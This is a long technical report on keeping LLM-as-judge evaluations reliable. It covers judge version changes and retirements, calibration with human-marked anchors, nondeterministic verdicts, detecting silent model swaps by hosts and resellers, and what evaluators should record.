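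Sunkavalli lost access to one of his judges, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through his study. He periodically sent every judge the same twelve essays to check that its behavior had not changed. Between the Portuguese and the English marking, all twelve requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed because the provider had closed the model to accounts like his. He kept its Portuguese marks and did not replace it.

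Sunkavalli reached all his judges through Bedrock, the model service run by Amazon's cloud company, AWS. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists Sonnet 4 as a "legacy" model from April 14, 2026 and as withdrawn on October 14. New customers cannot use a legacy model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of not using it. One of these rules probably explains why he lost access before the withdrawal date. Requests to the model now fail for everyone without a private arrangement.

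AWS is due to remove three more of his judges from Bedrock: both Llama models on March 30, 2027 and Sonnet 4.5 on April 8. After that, nobody will be able to repeat three of his five comparisons on Bedrock, although the Llama comparison could be run elsewhere because the weights are public. For models launched since September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* promises either six months' or 45 days' notice, depending on the model. Evaluators who want to compare the versions directly have to finish scoring with the old one within the notice period.

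### What human-marked anchors repair

Sunkavalli's remedy was to have the judge rescore a set of anchors, which are essays with human marks, whenever its version changes. The evaluator subtracts the human average on the anchors from the judge's average, then subtracts that difference from all the judge's marks. Sunkavalli tested this on 400 other essays, repeating the test with 200 random draws. Averaged over the panel of judges, the root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) was 191 points without anchors, 167 with 10, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

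He recommends 30 to 100 anchors, although most of the gain came from the first ten. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, found that rescaling a judge's scores was unreliable with fewer than about 40 anchors. Rescaling estimates a slope as well as an offset, which probably explains part of the difference. More elaborate corrections need even more labels. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a simple linear correction worked better with 100 anchors and a flexible neural one worked better with 1,500.

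Anchors corrected the averages very well. Sunkavalli simulated a school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 while its pupils' essays stayed the same. Without anchors, the school's average would have fallen by 133 points. With 100 anchors for each version, the false change averaged 0.1 points and was within 13 points in 95 per cent of simulated schools.

Individual marks remained poor. With a pass mark of 600 and the human marks as the standard, Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays in the set. Correcting its average cut this to 10 per cent but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1 to 16 per cent, so 26 per cent of essays still got the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that none of his judges should make such decisions unassisted.

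A single offset cannot fix a judge that is too generous to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones. On ENEM, the judges' marks averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below for the strongest. Part of that pattern is a statistical artefact, since essays that people happened to overmark are more likely to land in the top fifth. To check for this on ASAP, Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. The pattern held in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. Asking the judge several times makes its marks steadier but no closer to the human ones.

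Detecting a change takes less work than correcting it. Sunkavalli compared the old and new versions' marks on the same 20 essays, which is enough for a standard paired test to detect four of the five version changes at least 86 per cent of the time. The smallest change, Opus's 19 points, needed about 100 essays. The test needs no human marks, so an evaluator can run it on any items the old version has already scored.

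### Moved origin, changed order, lost resolution

An offset is the right remedy only if the new version shifts every score by about the same amount. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, set out in October what else can happen. They describe the score that a judge gives an item $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\bigl(w \cdot z(x) + b\bigr)$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the judge's assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights $w$ set how much each criterion counts, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ is an increasing function that turns the result into a mark on the scale. A new version can change $b$, $w$ or $g$.

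Suppose the old judge weights soundness and novelty equally, has $b = 0$ and reports the result as it is. Three research proposals then fare as follows:

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New $b$ (−1) | New $w$ (0.3 and 0.7) | Flattened $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| R | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

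If only the offset $b$ changes, every proposal's score shifts by the same amount, such as one point down. The order stays the same, so the evaluator can calibrate the new scores on anchors.

With new weights, R overtakes P. No conversion table can turn the old scores into the new ones, because an old 6.0 would have to become 5.2 for P and 6.8 for Q. In this case, the evaluator has to either rescore the earlier items with the new judge or keep using the old one, so that all the scores come from one version.

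If $g$ flattens, the judge has lost resolution. Its assessments may be as good as before, but it gives every proposal nearly the same mark, so the marks vary too little to calibrate. Zhang and Yang advise against using such a version.

The formula is an idealisation, since nobody observes $z$ and it assumes that both versions assess the proposals alike. Zhang and Yang had another AI model compare the two versions' written reasons for proposals whose score had moved by a point or more. The reasons were the same in substance in 19 per cent of these cases for Gemma, 16 per cent for Mistral and 46 per cent for Qwen. In most of the others, the new version criticised different things. No human checked these comparisons, but they suggest that versions often differ in $z$ as well.

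### Why the main tests used open-weight judges

Zhang and Yang wanted to be sure that any difference in scores came from the new version itself. They could not be sure of this with a hosted model, because its vendor can change the weights, or the software that runs them, without changing the model's name, a weakness Sunkavalli acknowledges in his own comparisons. Zhang and Yang therefore downloaded three pairs of open-weight models and identified each model by a revision hash, a code that changes if the files change. They also fixed the random seeds, which hosted services often do not allow.

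*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports how badly a hosted evaluator can behave even under a dated name. The same test on OpenAI's GPT-4o snapshot of August 6, 2024 gave an average effect of 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, which is plausible. But eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the test software, and an outsider has no weights to compare. (Evaluators do have some ways to check which model a service is running.)

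Zhang and Yang's judges scored 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had rated the soundness of those submissions and listed their flaws. Of the proposals, 48 served as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary). The other 300 formed a wider pool for testing whether results on the anchors carried over. The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the judges' scores. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

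| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Tau between the two versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Tau between two runs of the old version | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Tau between two runs of the new version | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
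| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Main failure | Origin | Order | Resolution |

Zhang and Yang tested a common belief that newer judges are stricter. Qwen and Mistral both became more lenient, so the belief does not hold as a general rule, but three pairs are too few to show which direction is more common.

The change in **Qwen**'s scores is the closest to a simple shift, and its anchors and pool agree. A straight-line conversion fitted to 40 or more proposals from the pool typically removed at least three quarters of the change in the average, but one fitted to the entire pool explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. As with the essays, the anchors therefore corrected Qwen's average far better than its individual scores.

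Gemma's version change shows how anchors can mislead. Compared with its predecessor, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. Its average shift therefore depends on the mix of good and bad proposals. On the anchors, half of which were deliberately clean or flawed, Gemma 4 looked clearly stricter. On the pool, the shift was about a third as large and statistically compatible with zero. Another problem was that the old version had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8. A line fitted to this narrow range had a slope of 2.5 and made the average error on other proposals many times worse.

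Mistral 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the pool the same score. All 252 answers were readable and the written reasons differed between proposals, so this was not a software fault. When asked to list defects without giving a score, the judge found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones, which its predecessor did not. It had lost only the ability to turn its criticisms into different scores. Rewording the prompt raised the spread of scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still below the old version's 0.94. On a separate test with 48 pieces of code, the judge's scores did not cluster on a single value.

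Zhang and Yang also report that 59 per cent of the top 30 per cent of proposals changed with the Mistral update. That figure needs some care because 38 per cent of the old version's top group changed when it scored the same proposals again, and nearly all the new scores are tied, so the new top group depends mostly on how the evaluator breaks ties.

To test whether the newer versions differ from the older ones just because they know more about the research, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and of Gemma the same facts about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, and irrelevant facts shrank it slightly more. But the relevant facts touched on only about 5 per cent of the flaws that reviewers had listed, so expert information might still narrow the gap.

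### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang turn the three failures into a test that an evaluator can run before adopting a new judge. Both versions score the anchors several times, which takes about 200 calls, and the evaluator then asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half the scores fall on one value, or does the new judge barely separate clean anchors from flawed ones (by less than 0.30 standard deviations)? If so, don't use it.
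2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's rankings agree with its own on a second run? If so, score everything again or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions disagree about more than 10 per cent of the anchors at the pass mark? If so, calibrate.

They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors than GPT-5.4, and the two disagreed on whether 12.5 per cent of the anchors passed. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the smaller V4 Flash. The rule recommended calibration for both pairs.

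For the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang then scored 220 proposals from the pool. The diagnosis held, but the problem was larger than the anchors had indicated, with a shift of 0.73 standard deviations and disagreement of 33 per cent. Calibrating on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19 per cent, but it could not change which proposals made the top 30 per cent, because the conversion they used never reverses the order of two scores.

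This is decent evidence for the third question and much weaker evidence for the other two. Neither hosted pair had lost resolution, so the first question has had no independent test on a failing judge. The second question is too strict. In all four pairs that Zhang and Yang ran repeatedly, the versions agreed less with each other than each did with itself. Even for the GPT pair, tau on the anchors was 0.85 between versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 within them. Anyone who followed the three questions literally would have rescored everything and never reached the third. In the tests on hosted models, the rule used only the thresholds from the first and third questions. The second needs some allowance for small changes in ranking.

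The audit needs few calls, but someone has to find anchors of known quality. Zhang and Yang put the minimum at about 24 anchors for a judge that works properly, with clean and flawed items deliberately included. When they drew eight anchors at random, they could not compare clean items with flawed ones in 62 per cent of the draws. They advise a larger check on the pool whenever a result falls near a threshold.

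### A changed judge or a changed product

All of this assumes the evaluator knows the judge has changed. A company that monitors a chatbot with a hosted judge may see only that the scores are falling. The chatbot may have become worse, or the vendor may have altered the judge. If the company guesses wrong, it may withdraw a good product or ignore a real fault.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors to tell whether the judge or the chatbot has changed. The company keeps a fixed set of human-labeled answers, and the current judge scores one of them at regular intervals, between the new answers. Because the chatbot cannot affect these old answers, a change in their scores means the judge has changed.

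A single score is noisy, so the method accumulates evidence. Let $y_i$ be the judge's score for the anchor drawn at step $i$ and $h_i$ its human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Li rescales the gap between them so that it also runs from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{y_i - h_i + 1}{2}$$

Before monitoring starts, the evaluator computes the average gap $q_0$ over the whole anchor set. The test for a harsher judge is then a running product:

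$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - \tilde g_i)\bigr)$$

The product works like the running stake in a series of bets that the judge has become harsher. The stake starts at 1, and each bet multiplies it by a factor. The size of each bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier results. If the judge has not changed, each factor averages 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. If the judge has become harsher, the gaps are mostly below $q_0$, the factors average more than 1 and the stake grows. A second product, with the sign reversed, tests for a more lenient judge.

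Suppose $q_0$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ stays at 1 and the judge's scores drop by 0.2. The gap falls to 0.4 and each factor becomes 1.1, so the product passes 100 after 49 anchor scores. With one anchor for every five new answers, this happens after about 245 new answers. Real scores vary, so the product rises less evenly.

The alarm level is based on Ville's inequality. If the judge has not changed, the chance that the product *ever* reaches a level $C$ is at most $1/C$. In Li's main dataset, people had rated five qualities, and each quality has two products to monitor, for a total of ten. Setting the alarm level at 100 for each product keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 10 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone checks.

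Ordinary significance tests become more likely to raise a false alarm the more often they are repeated, because each test has a small chance of error. Li also tried a z-test on a moving window of recent anchor scores, repeated with every new score at the 5 per cent level, which he describes as standard practice in the industry. It raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3 per cent for his method. Page–Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes, raised false alarms in only 8 per cent once he had tuned it, but it caught a subtle change of judge in only 8 per cent of runs.

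### The guard window

The anchor test runs beside the main monitor, which raises an alarm when the chatbot's scores fall. A harsher judge lowers those scores too, so the main alarm may go off before enough anchor evidence has built up. Li therefore has the evaluator wait for a guard window of $W$ further answers before blaming the product:

- If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within $W$ answers after the main alarm, the verdict is "judge".
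- If the main alarm goes off and no anchor alarm follows within $W$ answers, the verdict is "system", meaning the product.
- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is "none".

Li tested the rule on streams of 1,200 chat answers, with a change after the first 300. For every five answers, the judge also scored one of 200 anchors. In the first test he replaced the judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is slightly more lenient. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. Detection took a median of 498 answers.

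That perfect record is limited evidence. The main alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge was very unlikely to set it off. All 60 runs also replay the same swap with the answers in different random orders, so they show that the method reliably catches this change but not whether it would catch others. On a second dataset, of summaries, the method caught the same swap in 50 of 60 runs.

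The second test is harder. Li kept the same model but told it to mark more strictly, which does push the main monitor towards a false alarm. In half of the 120 runs the product also got worse. With a guard window of 300 answers, the verdict was correctly "judge" in 110 of the 120 runs. With a window of 50 it was wrong in 29. On the summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores further, all 120 runs were right. (Li's text gives 240, but his results list two sets of 60.)

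"Judge" counts as correct in those runs even when the product had also got worse. The rule isn't designed to separate simultaneous changes, so the company has to recalibrate the judge before it can say anything about the product. The system is also not especially good at catching a decline in the product when the judge stays the same. It caught the decline in 41 of 60 runs on the chat answers and 56 of 60 on the summaries, and most of the misses ended in "none".

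Having too few anchors makes the rule more likely to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. Li simulated a judge that became much harsher, using 50 anchors and scoring one anchor for every 20 answers. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the main alarm went off long before the anchor alarm could. Anchors have to be scored often enough to keep up with the main monitor. In Li's recommended setup, monitoring costs roughly two thirds as much as having the expensive judge score every answer, and anchors account for about a third of the monitoring cost.

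The company can detect the change without human labels by comparing the judge's new scores on the anchors with its old ones, as in Sunkavalli's check with 20 essays. It needs the labels afterwards to measure how far the new judge's scores are from people's and to correct them.

### Where fixed anchors fall short

Anchors can only show how a judge behaves on the kind of item they contain. Qwen's two versions showed no detectable difference in average score on the code samples, but the newer one was clearly more lenient on proposals. Mistral 3.2 worked on code but not on proposals. A company that checked its judge on only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Li's test pools all its anchors, so it could easily miss a change limited to one topic.

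If people's idea of a good answer changes, the old labels on the anchor answers no longer describe what the company wants, and the evaluator needs new ones. The answers themselves can also become outdated as products change. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), practical guides already advise rerunning the judge on the same labelled set when the judge changes. The paper warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them to correct another model's average score. Even moderate differences in those rates distorted the results, especially comparisons between models. Anchors written by last year's chatbot may cause the same problem when they are used to correct a newer one's scores.

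The judge's agreement with people can also fall when neither the judge nor the product has changed. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes how users may start to ask different things, so that more of the cases are ones the judge handles badly. Fixed anchors cannot detect this because they contain only the old cases. If the judge scores the new cases too harshly, Li's rule will wrongly indicate that the product has become worse.

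To detect this, an evaluator needs new human ratings of current traffic. Kleinkop and colleagues tested a system that compares the judge's scores with such ratings as they arrive and rewrites the judge's prompt when they diverge. On streams of 500 turns from online-shop conversations, rewriting the prompt could restore lost agreement, but no rewriting method or schedule was consistently best. The system also received a human rating for every turn as soon as the judge had scored it, which a company using an AI judge to save on human ratings would not have.

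## Repeating an evaluation whose judge runs on someone else's servers

A reader who wants to check a published result that relies on a hosted judge can try three things. They can recompute the figures from the judge's saved answers. They can send the same items to the judge again and see whether the results are similar. They can also look for proof that the same weights produced both sets of answers, because without it any difference might come from a change in the model.

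Other researchers can recompute the results of an evaluation that used a closed judge if the evaluator kept the raw answers and can share them. They can also call the judge again for as long as the vendor offers that version, though some verdicts will differ. They cannot prove which weights were used, because only the vendor can see which files its servers loaded.

| Where the judge runs | Recomputing the figures | Repeating the calls | Proving which weights ran |
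|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, vendor's service | Yes, from saved answers | While the vendor serves that version | Only with the vendor's help |
| Open-weight model, another company's service | Yes, from saved answers | Yes, there or on another host | Only with the host's help |
| Open-weight model, evaluator's own machine | Yes, from saved answers | Yes | Yes, by hashing the files |

In the last case, the evaluator publishes the hash of the weight files, and anyone can download files with the same hash and run them.

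### Why identical requests get different verdicts

A hosted model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0, where it always picks the token with the highest logit. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The logits for one customer's request therefore depend slightly on how many other customers are using the service.

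Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), call this varying load the primary reason that nearly all hosted models give inconsistent answers. They published code that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size, but only the server's operator can install it. Services may also send successive requests to different hardware, which adds further variation.

Rounding differences are tiny and change which token a judge picks only when two are almost tied. But a judge that reasons before its verdict writes hundreds of tokens, any of which may be a near-tie, and one different word can change the rest of the reasoning. The results in Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) are consistent with this. She ran GPT-4.1 as a judge at temperature 0 under eight sets of instructions and repeated each one unchanged. Between runs, 18 to 21 per cent of outcomes changed when the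 judge reasoned first, compared with 2 to 7 per cent when it printed only a verdict. The verdict-only judge was more consistent but not obviously better, since it called a tie on 43.5 per cent of prompts, compared with 18.5 per cent under the default instructions.

### How often verdicts change

Published rates of change at temperature 0 run from about 0.1 to 21 per cent, partly because researchers count different things.

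In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) used Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When they sent it the same requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels (2.7 per cent) changed, almost all of them low-confidence. The tasks were classification problems from published language research, such as deciding whether a post is hateful, so the figure applies to a judge that picks from a fixed list and writes no reasoning.

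*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate from a test in which AI models convert database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The judge changed its verdict on 16.2 per cent of repeated items at temperature 0. That rate is for one judge on one specialised task, and neither figure measures how often the verdicts were right.

The number of repeats matters too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that 2.9 per cent of Jev's judgments on a set of graded chemistry answers changed at least once over five passes. Another judge, Luna, gave the same judgment in both runs on 71 of 82 items. For the second run, the researchers bypassed the cache, a store of earlier answers. Cached answers would have matched automatically and made the judge look perfectly consistent.

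Setting the temperature to 0 makes verdicts more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. The test had just 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still changed on seven of them.

Judges on the same cloud platform can differ widely in how often they change their verdicts when an evaluation is repeated. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges on Google's cloud score the same answers ten times each. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 per cent across the tests. Gemini's changes were concentrated on a minority of items, where its verdict flipped about 40 per cent of the time.

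Yorke's 21.2 per cent, for the default instructions, is the highest of these rates. She compared two fairly well-matched models and counted any move between win, tie and loss, so small variations in the judge's assessments could often change the outcome. On repetition, 43 per cent of outcomes changed where the judge had called a tie in a separate run, compared with about 5 per cent where it had shown a strong preference.

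These changes mostly cancel in an average. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between Yorke's first two default runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, and the overall score rose from 52.8 to 54.0 out of 100. With Gemini as the judge, Ayyagari found the same leading models in all ten runs. But with the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs of the same judge, and Yorke's one-point change was enough to move a model from 11th place to 7th and back on a leaderboard of 28.

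So a repeated evaluation can reproduce an average even when a fifth of the individual verdicts change. Anyone comparing an old run with a new one needs to know how much two runs on the same day would have differed. Yorke had run the default judge in May and again in August under a name that did not fix the version, and 19 per cent of outcomes differed. Her same-day runs in October differed slightly more, so the gap between May and August is no evidence that OpenAI changed the model, though it doesn't rule out a small change.

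### Log-probability tracking

Tests built to detect changes in a model are far more sensitive than rerunning the evaluation. Chauvin and colleagues designed theirs for services that return log-probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Send the model a fixed prompt, the single letter "x", and ask for one token of output along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. Repeat the request to build up a reference sample, and do the same later for a second sample.
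3. Average each token's log-probability within each sample. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Shuffle the replies from both samples into two random groups many times, and recalculate the result each time. If few shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

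With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ for token $i$'s average log-probability in the two samples, and $n$ for the number of tokens, the quantity in step 4 is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|$$

Suppose the average log-probabilities for three tokens are −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in March and −0.62, −1.10 and −3.20 in June. The differences are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.20, so $S$ is 0.14. If shuffling the replies rarely gives more than 0.03, the evaluator can conclude that something changed. The evaluator needs to use averages because log-probabilities vary from call to call even when the model stays the same.

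An unrelated one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most changes to a model alter all its weights a little, which shifts its output probabilities on any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, and it could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand. A test based on exam questions was reliable only when one weight in sixteen was removed. LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less, was harder for every method to detect.

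### Tests that use only text

If a service doesn't provide log-probabilities, an evaluator has to compare the model's text outputs. Older tests of this kind need many calls to the model. One uses 100 algebra questions and compares the model's accuracy on each. Another, model equality testing, collects 50-token answers to 25 prompts and compares their distributions.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheaper way to detect changes to a model. They send it random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep the prompts that produce more than one first word. On these "border inputs", two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, and even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie so that only one of the words appears. The evaluator samples each border input 50 times at the start and a few times at each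 later check.

Three samples of one prompt would not be enough, because a judge evenly split between two words gives the same word all three times in a quarter of cases. The researchers therefore use five prompts and average the results.

The table compares the methods. AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The costs are for a year of monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

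| Test | Calls an hour | AUC | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing | 25 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Algebra questions | 100 | 0.88 | $332 |

The border-input result comes from a later experiment with more models, so small differences between its AUC and the others mean little. The border-input method costs more than log-probability tracking almost entirely because it makes 15 calls an hour instead of one.

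Both cheap methods have trouble with judges whose reasoning is hidden, which include many of the strongest closed models. The services that host these judges often withhold log-probabilities, and the border-input test requires the first word the model generates, which is part of the hidden reasoning. The test failed for this reason on two OpenAI open-weight models that Amazon hosts. The live trials also covered only inexpensive services, so how well border inputs work on leading closed models is still unknown.

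A vendor could also recognise the test prompts and return stored answers, or refuse requests for very short outputs. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when users accessed them through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own interface.

An evaluator who starts tracking a judge a year after the original evaluation can't use these tests to check whether the judge changed during that year, because there is no reference sample from the original period. When a test does raise an alarm, the evaluator needs to rescore the anchors to find out whether the judge's scores have moved, since new hardware can trigger an alarm as well as new weights.

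### The same open weights on different servers

A hosted judge can change even if its weights are open. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 hosted models every hour for over four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Most of the models they tracked were open-weight, but those models also changed more often. I estimate from their totals for each provider that an open-weight model changed about once a year and a closed one about once every four years. They saw no change in the 19 models they reached through OpenAI's own service.

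They had no independent record of what the providers had done. The hosting companies Lambda and Nebius declined to give details when asked, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

Two companies that host the same open-weight model may also run it differently. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) documents differences between providers in model variant, maximum text length, request format and speed. Some providers also quantise models, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Willison concluded in August 2025 that knowing the level of quantisation was not enough to predict how well a hosted model would perform.

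Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, built a public test because Kimi K2's performance varied between providers and users had no easy way to check it. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader version released in April 2026. Moonshot publishes its own service's scores on several benchmarks, with the exact settings, so that users can run the same benchmarks elsewhere and compare. This can reveal a badly configured host, but a host that matches Moonshot's scores on exam questions may still give harsher or more lenient ratings when its model is used as a judge.

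Even a model's original developer can serve it badly. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### What a model name doesn't prove

The model name in a request records what the evaluator asked for, which may not be the model that answered. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. Anyone who had used the smaller model as a judge and then repeated the evaluation there under the old name would have used a different judge. Chauvin and colleagues detected the switch using border inputs. It was one of eight changes they found among 53 hosted models in 23 days.

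Many services return the name of the model that answered, which is better evidence. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the returned name was the only sign of the switch.

The model name a service returns is still only the provider's claim about which model ran. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, call it "a service declaration, not a verified weight digest" (a digest is a hash). They list which of their judges they identified by hashing local files and which they know only by the name a service gave.

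Taking a provider's word for which model is running is riskier with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without saying how they obtain it. Researchers had used them in 187 papers, often in countries where the official services are unavailable. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the three resellers tested.

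Zhang and colleagues also fingerprinted 24 of the resellers' models by asking them carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. The team chose the three resellers partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may not hold for the rest of the market. A fingerprint that matches a cheaper model is good evidence of substitution but not proof, and a reseller may later replace a model that passed.

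In principle, a provider could use a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular set of weights produced an answer without revealing the weights, so this would work even for a closed judge. Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Another method, TOPLOC, needs much less computation, but both require the provider to take part.

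### Records that let others check the result

Since outsiders can't recover most of this information later, the evaluator has to record it during the run. A useful record contains:

- the service, the model name requested and the model name returned with each answer
- the date and time of every call
- the full prompt, including the rubric and the order of the answers
- the settings, such as temperature, output limit and amount of reasoning
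- the judge's raw answers, and the program that extracted the verdicts from them

LLJ Cards, the checklist by Chehbouni and colleagues, covers the judge's version, the date of access, the settings and the parts of the prompt. It also has evaluators state whether the judge is proprietary and, if so, whether they offer an open-source alternative. It has no entry for the judge's raw answers, although a reader needs them to recompute the result once the judge is no longer available.

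Yorke published the raw answers from every run, along with the dated model version and the exact code and data versions. She reports that her May and August runs used a model name that didn't specify a fixed version, and she keeps them separate from the main results. Šuppa and Kopčan recorded every response and the date of the model snapshot. For data with sharing restrictions, they plan to release row numbers, hashes and scripts that rebuild the test from the original source. They state that others can reproduce their results from the recorded responses, but not exactly from new calls to the model.

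Other researchers disclose gaps in how they specified or recorded the judge's version. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used "jev-latest", a name that always points to the newest version, without logging which version answered. A separate test on the same day did log it, and all 2,250 replies came from version 1.13.0, so the main runs very likely used that version too. Ayyagari also requested models by general names instead of dated ones, but checked that the version each service reported stayed constant throughout.

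### When the vendor retires the judge

Even with good records, an evaluator can lose access to a closed model. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but Google withdrew the older one from its platform during the study. Sunkavalli similarly lost access to Claude Sonnet 4.

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing the weights means an old judge could be run again, but the company still retires models from public use. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company's reason, that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

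Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retiring models. Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3 and kept it available because it was popular, but according to The Decoder, the company has made no similar commitment for future models. Researchers who want to repeat an evaluation with another retired Claude judge therefore depend on Anthropic choosing to bring it back.

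## Correcting a benchmark average with human labels

Evaluators often want a single number from a judge, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct or safe. Errors in individual verdicts rarely cancel out, so they usually make this number inaccurate. Two standard methods correct the number using a sample of human labels.

### Why the judge's pass rate is biased

Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that people would pass and $p$ the share that the judge passes. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of truly good answers that it passes. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. The answers it passes are the good ones it recognises plus the bad ones it misses:

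$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

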